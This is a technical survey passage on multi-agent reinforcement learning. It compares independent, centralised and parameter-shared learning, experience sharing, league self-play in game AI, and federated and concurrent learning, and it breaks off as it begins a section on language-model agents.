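The best-known case for independent learning is independent PPO (IPPO). Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge with critics that received only local observations, though all the agents shared one network. They compared its median win rates with those of MAPPO, whose critic receives the full state.

| StarCraft map | IPPO | MAPPO |
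|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100% | 100% |

The MAPPO figures came from another group's early results, so tuning could explain part of the gap. But when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own system full-state critics, it did substantially worse on several hard maps. IPPO also beat QMIX on three hard maps. IPPO's limit on the size of policy changes seems to matter, because performance was poor without it and a lower learning rate did not make up for its absence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the limit reduces non-stationarity by preventing disastrous updates.

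Later comparisons are more mixed than these results. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms considered the best on StarCraft and simulated football may do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative tasks. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) had four robots move shelves in a simulated warehouse. Robots trained with IPPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode, while those trained with MAPPO made 0.12. However, MAPPO did better than IPPO in a foraging game with three agents and limited vision.

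Cardei and colleagues also show that agents can score well while coordinating poorly. They penalised agents for picking the same job in a task where agents divide up jobs. The penalty reduced clashes by 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learning, but changed each method's task score by less than 0.4%. Even with the penalty, independent Q-learning agents clashed nearly twice as often as QMIX agents.

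*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif et al., 2026) gives the most tightly controlled comparison of central and independent Q-learning. Two predators chased two prey on a small grid, and the learners used plain tables, so network design couldn't affect the result. Central Q-learning, which gave each team one table covering its 25 joint actions, did worse than independent Q-learning for both predators and prey. Each central agent chose its action by averaging the table's values over its partner's actions, as joint-action learners do. When both predators instead took the joint action rated highest in the table, they caught fast prey with unlimited stamina in 23.7 steps rather than 40.8. That gain vanished on a larger grid, where the team had usually never tried the highest-rated joint action.

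On the larger grid, the tie-breaking rule affected which method finished games sooner. The usual code for independent Q-learning breaks ties by taking the first action in the list, while this central version broke them at random. With those defaults, games between independent learners ended sooner in five of six settings, but when both methods broke ties at random, games between central learners ended sooner in five. One predator could also catch prey alone in this study, so the task did not require teamwork.

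Many benchmarks don't contain the problems that theory predicts for independent learners. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* considers independent learning adequate for simple cooperative tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it surprisingly strong where agents have symmetrical roles. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think the trap in the climbing game doesn't arise in StarCraft battles because agents can coordinate one step after another.

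Methods that use extra information during training, such as MAPPO and QMIX, can still fail when agents must act together and lose points for failed attempts. In one of the two-agent foraging tests by Cardei and colleagues, MAPPO earned a nearly perfect return of 0.984. Christianos and colleagues used a version in which both agents had to pick up the food together, and a failed attempt lost 0.6 points while a success earned 1. If an agent's partner acts randomly and tries to pick up the food one time in five, the agent loses an average of 0.28 points by trying. In this version, MAPPO, QMIX and the other standard methods got returns of about zero or less, and only Pareto-AC and its variant did significantly better.

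## Is it still multi-agent learning if all agents share one network?

A StarCraft team whose marines all use one network is still a multi-agent system under the Markov game definition, because the outcome of each marine's action depends on what the others do. If we count learners instead, it is single-agent, because one learner updates one policy, as in Ape-X. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different expectations about what training can achieve.

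### One controller or many copies

A central controller chooses the team's whole joint action, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. Under parameter sharing, each agent runs its own copy of the network on its own observation and chooses only its own action. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing parameter sharing with central control. In self-play, copies of one policy take opposite sides of a game.

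A central controller can learn any probability distribution over joint actions, but copies of a network that choose separately can only produce a product of their individual distributions, π(a₁ | o₁; θ) · π(a₂ | o₂; θ). *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* calls these "joint" and "factored" controllers, and points out that some joint policies have no factored equivalent. In an example from *A Cordial Sync* (2020), two teammates play rock-paper-scissors against an adversary who knows their joint policy. Their best plan is to make the same move as each other, using each move a third of the time. If they choose separately and each mixes the moves evenly, they match only a third of the time.

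The same unit can therefore be an agent in one system but not in another, even within one game. Each marine in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is an agent because it chooses its own action. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, which uses one network to select which units to command, what they should do and where. AlphaStar is a central controller for its army, so its marines are not agents. It still plays against another decision-maker, the opposing player.

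### Two agents that have to differ

Suppose two agents with identical observations each choose action A or B, and earn a reward of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) call this the XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If both agents choose independently using one policy that picks A with probability p, agent 1 picks A and agent 2 picks B with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so their actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where it equals one half, and more training can't raise it above that.

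With separate policies, agent 1 can always pick A and agent 2 can always pick B, which succeeds every time. Fu and colleagues prove that policy gradients can find such a solution. To see how, write p = ½ + x for agent 1 and q = ½ + y for agent 2. The probability of success is then:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½ − 2xy

This rises above one half when x and y have opposite signs. Agent 1's gradient is −2y and agent 2's is −2x, so every update widens the gap between x and y, by 20% if the step size is 0.1. Starting from p = 0.52 and q = 0.50, the agents settle on opposite actions after about 22 updates. Sharing one network forces x = y, so the formula becomes ½ − 2x², which is highest at x = 0, where it equals one half.

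*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes parameter sharing as this kind of constraint, θᵢ = θⱼ for every pair of agents. In the paper's larger version of the game, an even number n of agents earns a reward only if the first half all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. An unlabelled shared policy gets at most 2/2ⁿ of the best possible reward, or about 0.2% for ten agents. The loss can be smaller with other payoffs. In a game from *HyperMARL* (2024), two agents earn 1 for different actions and 0.5 for the same one, so a shared policy can reach 0.75.

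Including each agent's number in the input removes the obstacle without adding a second network. The shared network can then learn "agent 1 picks A, agent 2 picks B" and succeed every time. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves more generally that if every observation identifies its agent, a single policy can reproduce the best individual policy for each agent. The proof covers only what a policy can represent, and very different roles may still be hard for a real network to learn. Fu and colleagues found that separate or agent-specific policies improved MAPPO in many StarCraft and simulated football scenarios.

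Agents that share one network still need labels to coordinate reliably in the XOR game, even if they all see the same coin toss. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that a shared random signal lets agents who act separately alternate perfectly between the game's two solutions. But each agent needs its own way of reading the signal, with heads meaning A for one and B for the other. Unlabelled copies would all read it the same way, so whichever way the coin landed, their chance of choosing different actions would still be at most one half.

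The XOR game is an extreme case, because agents in most environments are in different places and see different things. Memory can also let agents with the same policy act differently, once their histories differ. If the game repeats, both agents can follow the rule "choose at random until we differ, then keep your last action". They need two rounds on average to succeed, and never fail afterwards.

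Designers can also share only part of a network. *Prism* (2026) compares methods that range from a separate network for each agent to one network for all, with or without labels. Some methods in between give each cluster of similar agents its own network, and others give each agent a different pruned version of a common one.

### What does a shared policy optimise?

*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) explains that when a learner pools every agent's experience to update a shared policy, the update is on average the same as picking one agent at random and improving its reward while the other agents keep the current policy. Every agent then switches to the new policy.

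When a team has a common reward, training the shared network amounts to gradient ascent on a single objective. In the XOR game, each agent's gradient is 1 − 2p, and the two sum to 2 − 4p, the derivative of the objective 2p(1 − p). Describing the team as a single learner works well here, except that unlabelled copies are limited in what they can do.

Treating agents that share a network as a single learner works badly when they are opponents. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Its average payoff against a copy of itself is zero, as any policy's would be, because whatever one copy wins the other loses. A learner that tried to maximise this payoff would have nothing to improve. Self-play instead holds the opposing copy fixed. Against that copy, paper earns 0.4 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.4, so the update makes paper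 more likely. The opponent then gets the new policy too, which returns the average payoff to zero. If paper becomes the most common move, the next updates will favour scissors.

Even when all agents share one set of parameters, the learner still faces the moving target of a multi-agent problem, because each update also changes how the other agents behave. This is why self-play systems often keep old versions of a policy as opponents. A policy trained only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat ones it defeated earlier.

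### Sharing experience but not parameters

Agents can also keep separate policies and learn from one another's experience. Christianos and colleagues' 2020 method, Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC), gives each agent i its own policy parameters φᵢ and critic parameters θᵢ. The agent minimises this policy loss:

L(φᵢ) = −log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; φᵢ) · Aᵢ − λ Σₖ wₖ · log π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ) · Aₖ

The first term is the usual actor-critic loss on the agent's own experience. The sum covers every other agent k, whose observation, action and reward agent i treats as if they were its own. The advantage Aₖ = rₖ + γV(o′ₖ; θᵢ) − V(oₖ; θᵢ) uses agent i's critic. Since agent k chose the action with a different policy, the loss includes an importance weight:

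wₖ = π(aₖ | oₖ; φᵢ) / π(aₖ | oₖ; φₖ)

The critic's squared errors get the same weights. IMPALA uses such ratios to correct for an older version of one policy, while SEAC uses them to correct for another agent's current policy. Most of the weights that Christianos and colleagues measured were between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents' policies were similar but not identical. They set λ, the weight on other agents' experience, to 1.

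The ratio corrects for differences in how agents choose actions, but not for differences in which agents they work with. For example, when robot 1 in a two-robot warehouse learns from robot 2's experience, that experience comes from working with robot 1, whereas robot 1 works with robot 2. The two situations are alike if the robots behave similarly, which fits the method's assumption that one agent's experience is useful for the others' learning. SEAC requires agents to have the same sets of observations and actions, but their reward functions can differ.

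Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with independent actor-critic learners and with one shared policy trained on all agents' data. All three methods ran four copies of each environment in parallel. The table shows average returns over five training runs, using the best saved policies from each run.

| Task | Independent | One shared policy | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators chasing prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
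| Foraging, three agents, large grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Foraging, two agents who must cooperate | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Warehouse, four robots, 10 × 11 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Warehouse, four robots, 10 × 20 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

On the hardest warehouse task, SEAC's final training returns were about 70% higher than those of independent learning and about 160% higher than those of the shared policy. MADDPG outperformed SEAC on the predator task, with a score of 2.04, and QMIX did so on cooperative foraging, with 0.79, but both learned almost nothing on most of the other tasks. In a StarCraft battle that gave a reward only at the end, SEAC's marines learned to run away.

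Christianos and colleagues suggest that independent learners suffered because they improved at different rates. The first robot to learn to deliver shelves would take all the requests, leaving the others little chance to practise. The shared policy improved quickly but then levelled off, which they attribute to the robots being unable to develop different behaviour. SEAC combined fast early learning with separate policies, and it took only 0.4% to 3.9% more processing time than independent learning. The shared policy made the agents identical, so the comparison doesn't show how SEAC would perform against a shared network that uses agent labels.

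"Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes its method, SEAC, from systems such as A3C and IMPALA. According to the paper, those systems also pool experience from many actors, but only to speed up one agent's learning and break correlations in its data. SEAC is meant to help several agents learn at a similar pace in one environment.

In SUPER, a method by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, agents share only a little of their experience. Each agent trains its own deep Q-network from its own replay memory. It also sends the others the steps with the largest error, which is the gap between predicted and target values that Ape-X also uses for priorities. In one version, an agent shares a step if its error would be in the top 10% of the agent's last 1,500 errors.

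Their main test was Pursuit, in which several agents have to surround a target from different sides. SUPER raised the total reward from 181.4 to 454.5 after 800,000 training steps. Sharing every step, which is equivalent to giving all the agents one replay memory, was not significantly better than sharing nothing, and neither was sharing a small random selection. Performance was best when agents shared between 1% and 10% of their steps.

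Ape-X did well with one memory shared by hundreds of actors, but all of that experience trained a single policy for a single MDP. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't establish why indiscriminate sharing failed in Pursuit, but their result shows that pooling all experience does not always help when there are several learners.

SUPER beat a shared network in Pursuit, where agents need different roles. The two performed roughly equally in a team battle, and SUPER did clearly worse in a task where prey had to escape predators. SUPER also beat SEAC, which was still below the no-sharing baseline in Pursuit at 800,000 steps and took about eight million to catch up. SUPER and SEAC differ in more than their sharing rules, because SEAC is an actor-critic method and can't reuse old experience as a deep Q-network can.

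### Many machines and one game

A multi-agent system can use the same actors and learners as IMPALA or SEED RL if each environment contains a whole game. In *Efficient Distributed Framework for Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Qi, Zhang and colleagues built such a system for StarCraft teams, with many actors collecting battles for one learner. They had to keep a separate memory state for every agent in every copy of the battle so that no agent would act on information from another battle.

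OpenAI Five did this on a much larger scale for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes one policy with about 159 million parameters. Five copies of it controlled a team's heroes, each with its own memory state. Teammates share their vision, so the copies had almost identical observations, as in the XOR game. Each copy was also given a label for its hero, which allowed the copies to act differently.

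Berner and colleagues specify that the heroes' copies of the network had identical parameters. An earlier description by OpenAI mentions a "separate LSTM" (a network with a memory) for each hero, which could be misread to mean that the system learned five sets of parameters.

The heroes shared so much information that a central controller could in principle have run the whole team. But each hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions at a typical step, so the controller would have had to choose among more than 10¹⁹ joint actions. Using a copy of one policy for each hero avoided this. The heroes also sometimes had different objectives, because a setting called "team spirit" controlled how much each hero valued its own reward relative to the team's. More selfish settings worked better early in training.

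Ordinary processors ran the matches, one group of GPUs chose the actions, and another group of up to 1,536 GPUs averaged their gradients to update the policy. In 80% of games, the latest policy played itself, so ten copies of one network were in the match. In the other 20%, it played a past version. The system chose past version i with probability pᵢ, proportional to e^(qᵢ), where qᵢ was a quality score. Whenever the current policy beat version i, the score changed as follows:

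qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01/(N pᵢ)

N is the number of stored versions. A loss left the score unchanged, so old versions that had become easy to beat gradually dropped out. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0.

AlphaStar trained 12 policies at the same time, each with its own learner and 16,000 concurrent matches. Three were "main agents", one for each StarCraft race. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" did the same for the whole population. The system regularly stored frozen copies of these policies, almost 900 in total. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

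The main agents played 35% of their games against the latest main agents, 50% against opponents drawn from all past players, and 15% against earlier main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. Among all past players, the probability of choosing an opponent was proportional to (1 − w)ᵏ, where w is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and k controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With k = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the hardest opponent gets 71% of the games and the easiest gets about 1%.

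In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried a similar approach with far less computing power and only one race. A scaled-down copy of AlphaStar's league kept settling on one of two early attacks. They therefore started some exploiters from policies that imitated particular human strategies, and let exploiters build on earlier versions instead of repeatedly restarting. Their final run had one main agent and eight exploiters, played 25.7 million matches in 57 days, and produced 583 stored models. The main agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players.

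| System | Policies in training | Concurrent matches | Opponents of the main policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 1 | Varied | 80% latest version, 20% past versions |
| AlphaStar | 12 | 192,000 | 35% latest main agents, 50% past players, 15% forgotten opponents and exploiters |
| TStarBot-X | 9 | 6,720 | 25% itself, 60% past players, 15% forgotten opponents |

All three systems combined parallel copies with coupled play, and we can infer little about the number of agents in a match from the number of learners. OpenAI Five trained one policy in matches with ten heroes, while AlphaStar trained 12 policies in matches with two players.

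### Counting by the problem or by the learner

Han and colleagues give a good reason to use the single-agent description. Once the system has picked an opponent, the learner can treat it as part of the environment and apply a single-agent algorithm. This treatment is exact if the opponent is frozen, just as it is for Littman's random soccer player. All three systems used policy-gradient methods that also work in single-agent tasks. For someone writing the update code or estimating the cost of training, the number of learners may be more useful than the number of agents.

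Even if each match against a frozen player is an MDP, the sequence of opponents, and therefore of training problems, depends partly on what the main policy has learned. As the policy improves, the system stores new versions of it, changes how often it plays old ones, and, in a league, trains exploiters against it.

For teams, the question is whether removing one copy would change the task for the others. If one of Ape-X's 360 actors stops, the other games continue as before and the learner gets less data, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes face a harder match when they lose a teammate. Sharing parameters doesn't affect this difference. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), a theoretical comparison of single-agent and multi-agent learning, reaches a compatible result. It finds that sharing parameters reduces the range of policies the agents can represent but doesn't change which kinds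 of task favour the multi-agent approach.

The number of learners is also a poor predictor of how well a policy will do against new opponents. After beating OG, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting games that its opponents abandoned, but 29 teams still beat it.

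## What if agents learn in separate environments and exchange knowledge?

Ape-X's actors play separate games but all train one policy for one task. Several lines of research study agents that also act in separate environments but are more independent. Each may have its own task or its own policy, or may serve a customer who bears the consequences of its mistakes. The agents help one another by exchanging experience, gradients or parameters.

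### One system, many customers

*Concurrent Reinforcement Learning from Customer Interactions* (Silver, Newnham and colleagues, 2013) considers a company that deals with many customers at the same time and wants to maximise an outcome such as revenue or loyalty, which depends on the whole sequence of contacts with each customer. If the system waited for one sequence to end before learning from it, it would repeat the same mistakes with everyone else, so it has to learn from sequences still in progress. The rewards collected during learning also matter in this setting, whereas a bad game of Breakout during A3C training wastes only computing time.

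In *Concurrent PAC RL*, Guo and Brunskill (2015) draw the same boundary with multi-agent learning as the coupling test, but point out that an action's outcome in one task may provide useful information about another. One of their examples is a decision-maker coordinating the repair of many cars of the same make.

They took an existing exploration algorithm, ran it on K identical copies of an MDP with all the experience pooled, and bounded the total number of actions that fall more than ε short of the best. Dividing the bound without sharing by the bound with sharing gives a speedup of roughly:

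cK / (c + K − 1), where c = S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

S is the number of states. If c is 1,000, ten copies give a speedup of 9.9, a thousand copies give 500, and 100,000 copies give only 990. The gain levels off because the system has to choose an action for every copy before it sees any results. If all the copies start in the same state, it may try a bad first move in thousands of them when a few would have been enough. The formula compares two worst-case bounds, so it doesn't predict a measured speedup. In a test on a nine-square grid, though, the total number of mistakes rose only slightly between one copy and ten.

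### Coordinated exploration

In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) looked for ways to avoid such duplicated effort. Each agent in their setting has its own state, and its next state depends only on that state and its own action. The agents therefore cannot affect one another's states as they could in a Markov game, even though the paper describes them as learning "in a common environment". A follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018), uses the clearer phrase "identical environments".

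They measure the average regret per agent, which is the reward that agents lose by not knowing the best policy from the start:

Regret(K) = (1/K) Σₖ E[ R* − total reward of agent k ]

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy argue that a group of agents needs three properties to explore efficiently. Adaptivity means using the other agents' data as soon as it arrives. Commitment means carrying through a plan that takes many steps to reveal anything. Diversity means dividing the possibilities among the agents.

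An example with a row of 100 positions shows why agents need to commit to a guess. Every agent starts in the middle and has 150 steps. One end gives 100 points and the other takes away 100, but the agents don't know which is which. With Thompson resampling, each agent draws a new guess about the environment before every step, so it moves left or right at random. After 150 steps it is typically about 12 positions from the middle, while the ends are about 50 away. Adding agents did not reduce the regret per agent.

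In seed sampling, which Dimakopoulou and Van Roy propose, each agent draws its random numbers once and keeps them. About half the agents go left and half go right, and they keep going until one reaches an end. All the agents then learn which end gives the reward, and those heading the wrong way turn back.

For an unknown reward with a normal distribution, agent k's guess is:

θ̂ₖ = μ + σzₖ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's current belief, and zₖ is the agent's seed. Suppose the group starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 110. An agent with a seed of 1.2 guesses 12.6, and one with a seed of −0.5 guesses −5.2, so they will probably try different things. If an agent in the group then observes a reward of 4, with a noise variance of 1, the two guesses become 5.2 and 3.5. The seeds haven't changed, but the guesses are now much closer because the group's uncertainty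 has shrunk.

In the parallel-chains problem, agents do better when they explore different chains. Each agent picks one of ten chains and can't switch, and only the last step of a chain gives a reward. The group's initial belief about chain c has mean 0 and variance 100 + c, so chain 10 is slightly more uncertain than the rest. In concurrent UCRL, every agent assumes the best plausible value for each chain. Since the agents share all their data, they make identical assumptions and all choose chain 10. Once enough of them have finished it, agents that start later choose chain 9, and so on. Concurrent UCRL needed 100,000 agents to reach the regret per agent that seed sampling reached with 100. Thompson resampling did as well as seed sampling here, because the rule against switching forces its agents to commit.

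Regret per agent can fall as the group grows because agents start and move at random times. In a larger group, more of the other agents have yet to start or have not gone far in the wrong direction when the first useful result arrives. In a harder test, 10,000 agents searched random networks of 100 points for the best ten-step path. Compared with seed sampling, total regret was 49.9% higher with concurrent UCRL and 191% higher with Thompson resampling.

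Dimakopoulou and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks. Each agent trains its own value function on the common memory, after adding noise to the recorded rewards. Each agent's seed fixes its noise, so the agents interpret the same data differently, but each does so consistently.

Although these environments are uncoupled, the agents' exploration choices depend on each other. If several agents are about to finish chain 10, another agent has less reason to try it. The group's belief about the environment acts as an additional shared state that every agent's observations change. Ape-X's exploration rates showed a weaker form of this dependence. The dependence disappears once the environment is known, when each agent's best policy is again that of a single MDP. Even before then, one controller could plan for all the agents, because they have pooled data and a common objective.

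### Federated and multi-task learning

Pooling data is risky when the environments differ. Tse, Chan and Chen (2024), in *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of agents that each learn to swing up a pendulum in a different wind. Their method estimates how similar the environments are and draws more training data from similar ones. Even if it assigns two environments to different groups with certainty, each agent still gives the other's data e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight it gives to data from its own group. Guo and Brunskill's method instead explores each environment first, sorts the environments into groups, and pools data only within a group. If every environment turns out to be different, its guarantee is about the same as for learning separately.

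In federated reinforcement learning, agents keep their raw experience to themselves and exchange gradients, parameters or summary statistics. A central server usually sends out parameters θ, each agent takes several gradient steps in its own environment, and the server averages the results. Doan (2020), in *Local Stochastic Approximation*, shows that the same scheme covers multi-task reinforcement learning, where the aim is one policy that does well on average across several tasks:

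maximise J(θ) = (1/M) Σ J_c(θ)

M is the number of agents, and J_c is the expected return in agent c's environment.

Valcarcel Macua, Tukiainen and colleagues (2017), in *Diff-DAC*, removed the server. Each agent in their network has its own version of a task, such as balancing a pole of a particular length and mass. It takes a gradient step on its own data and then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

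θₖ ← Σₗ cₗₖ θ̂ₗ

Here θ̂ₗ stands for neighbour l's parameters after its gradient step, and cₗₖ is the weight that agent k gives them. Repeated averaging spreads information through the network until all agents have the same policy. GALA mixes parameters in a similar way, but its learners all have the same task.

Theorists have studied how much agents gain from such exchanges. *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026) describes linear speedup as the standard result for identical environments, meaning that each of M agents needs about 1/M as many samples as it would alone. (It calls this setting multi-agent reinforcement learning while "departing from Markov games", so the term doesn't imply that agents affect one another's environments.) *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves a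 bound on average regret per agent that falls as 1/√M, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound. Not every convergence proof shows a speedup, and Doan's error bound, for example, does not shrink as agents are added.

When the environments differ, the speedup from adding agents holds only down to an error floor. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* that, with M agents, their basic method needs on the order of 1/(Mε³) trajectories per agent to come within ε of its target. This holds only if M is not too large and ε is above a floor that depends on how much the environments differ. The target is the average return the agents would get if each used its own best policy, which a shared policy usually can't reach.

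The bound is too loose to show how high the floor is in practice. It grows in proportion to ε_P/(1 − γ)³, where ε_P is the largest difference between two environments' next-state probabilities. With γ = 0.95, as in the paper's experiments, a difference of only 0.01 makes the bound at least 80, leaving aside constant factors, yet no policy can have a return above 20 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem does establish that the floor vanishes as the environments become identical.

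*Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives similar guarantees for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, when the agents' environments differ in both transitions and rewards. Part of the difficulty is "client drift", in which each agent moves towards the solution for its own environment between rounds of averaging. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, groups the existing remedies into personalised policies, regularisation and better ways of combining the agents' updates.

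### One policy for different environments

Labbi and colleagues also prove that the best common policy for several environments may have to act at random or remember what it has tried. A single MDP, by contrast, always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

A small example shows both effects. An agent stands in a room with two doors. One is locked, and the other leads to a room that pays one point at every later step. The left door opens in environment 1 and the right door in environment 2. With γ = 0.95, the common policies compare as follows:

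| Common policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try the left door | 19.0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Pick a door at random each time | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Try left first, then right | 19.0 | 18.05 | 18.5 |

Separate policies would earn 19 in both environments. Methods that can only produce fixed choices, such as federated Q-learning, are limited to 9.5 here.

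The same example shows an error in the derivation of Diff-DAC. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues average the tasks' rewards and transition probabilities and treat the result as a single MDP. In the averaged environment, the left door has a 50% chance of opening on every attempt, so always trying it has a value of 18.1, while its true average across the two environments is 9.5. Labbi and colleagues note that averaging works when only the rewards differ. The error may have little effect on the algorithm, since each agent's updates use returns from its own task. In the experiments by Valcarcel Macua and colleagues, Diff-DAC could outperform both an earlier distributed method and centralised training.

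### A third type of problem?

Wu and Zeng (2022), in *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with A Distributed Deep Solution*, propose a new category alongside single-agent and multi-agent learning. They distinguish cooperative learning from learning to cooperate. Robot soccer players learn to cooperate, because they acquire skills such as passing and covering for one another. Agents in separate environments can learn cooperatively by sending each other what they learn, but the designers build in this exchange, and the trained policies need not involve teamwork.

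Wu and Zeng's main example is self-driving cars. At first, one car learns to drive in one neighbourhood, which is single-agent learning. Then several cars learn in different neighbourhoods of the same city and exchange knowledge, so a car can benefit from situations that only another car has encountered. They call this group-agent learning. Finally, the cars leave their neighbourhoods and meet on the same roads, and the problem becomes multi-agent.

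One could object that the second stage is just a set of uncoupled MDPs with communication. Wu and Zeng define a "group MDP" by adding three items to an ordinary MDP: the agent's number, the list of agents in the group, and a queue of knowledge received from the others. None of these changes how the car's environment responds to a given action. They describe how the agent learns, as a replay memory does, and so don't create a new type of problem.

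Wu and Zeng argue that parallel methods are unsuitable because each agent may have its own goal and parameters. A3C, by contrast, has one objective and one set of parameters. This difference affects the number of objectives and parameter sets, but not whether the agents are coupled. The combination also isn't new, since multi-task learning already allowed for different tasks, and Diff-DAC's agents exchanged knowledge without a central server five years earlier. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022) likewise places its problem between the single-agent and multi-agent settings. "Group-agent" is a reasonable name for a way of learning, but the claim that it is a third type of problem is too strong.

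| Method | Environments | What the agents exchange | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Brunskill, basic version | Identical | All experience | One |
| Seed sampling | Identical | All experience | One per agent while exploring |
| Labbi and colleagues | May differ | Parameters, through a server | One |
| Diff-DAC | May differ | Parameters, between neighbours | One in the end |
| Wu and Zeng | May differ in principle | Gradients | One per agent |

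The case for calling this multi-agent reinforcement learning would be stronger if agents chose what to send and their messages affected one another's rewards, because sending a message would then be an action in a Markov game. Wu and Zeng's algorithm, DDA3C, instead uses a fixed rule to send every gradient to every agent.

DDA3C was tested on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a point per step, up to 100. A single agent's score fluctuated throughout 50,000 episodes. Two agents learned separately for 20,000 episodes, then began sharing gradients, and both stayed at 100. In a group of six, five agents learned a stable policy, but the sixth, which was doing badly before the sharing began, never recovered.

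This is weak evidence that sharing helps. When the agents began sharing, they also switched from updating after every episode to averaging several gradients, which could stabilize learning even for a single agent. The gradients may also transfer poorly. A3C's threads compute gradients from nearly the same parameters, but agents that have trained apart for thousands of episodes may have very different networks, so a change that improves one can harm another. All the agents also had the same task, so the harder part of the proposal remains untested.

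Wu, Zeng and Mu (2025) acknowledge in *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* that the earlier method required agents to share the same environment and algorithm. In the new version, agents trained with A2C, PPO and another actor-critic method exchange whole networks and scores. An agent can follow a better-scoring peer's suggested action or adopt its network. Across 43 Atari games with three agents each, 96% of the 129 agents learned faster than they did alone, and 72% learned over 100 times faster.

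An agent that adopts a stronger peer's network gets much of that peer's ability at once, so some of these speedups may reflect how unequal the three algorithms were. The most elaborate rule for choosing actions also tries several peers' suggestions from the current state to see where each leads. This requires returning to a saved state after each trial, which is possible in an emulator but not with a car on a road. Wu and colleagues gave each agent its own game, so the results concern faster learning in uncoupled environments.

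### When separate environments become coupled

Whether environments are separate depends on how people use the system, and this can change after training. Guo and Brunskill's car repairs are independent until two cars need the same lift or the last spare part. A shop's customers are independent until one tells another about a discount and the second refuses to pay full price. The shop's reward from the second customer then depends on how it treated the first. If one system serves both, the problem still has a single decision-maker and isn't a game, but the system can no longer treat the customers as separate copies of one task.

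Dimakopoulou and Van Roy list self-driving vehicles among the applications of concurrent learning, with one agent per vehicle. Their model fits this application only while the vehicles don't affect one another. Suppose a main road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for each additional learning car on it, and a side road always takes 15. A car that trains alone learns to take the main road. If 20 cars with that policy share the road, each trip takes 29 minutes, and any one of them would do better on the side road. With six cars on the main road and 14 on the side road, every trip takes 15 minutes.

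Exchanging knowledge beforehand would not have prevented the jam, because none of the cars had met another on the main road. Training more cars in separate neighbourhoods would only give a more precise estimate of how long the drive takes when the road is empty.

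## Which setting does the training of language-model agents belong to?

With language models, "agent" can mean one attempt at a question, a helper that another model calls, a role in a workflow or a player in a game. The agents affect one another's transitions or rewards in only some of these arrangements.

A language model is a policy that produces text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* describes the usual training setup, in which the model gets one reward when the text is complete, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model can search the web or run code, the results are added to the state. A model that works alone acts in an MDP, even if it makes hundreds of searches.

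| Arrangement | Coupling | Policies in training | Who receives the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
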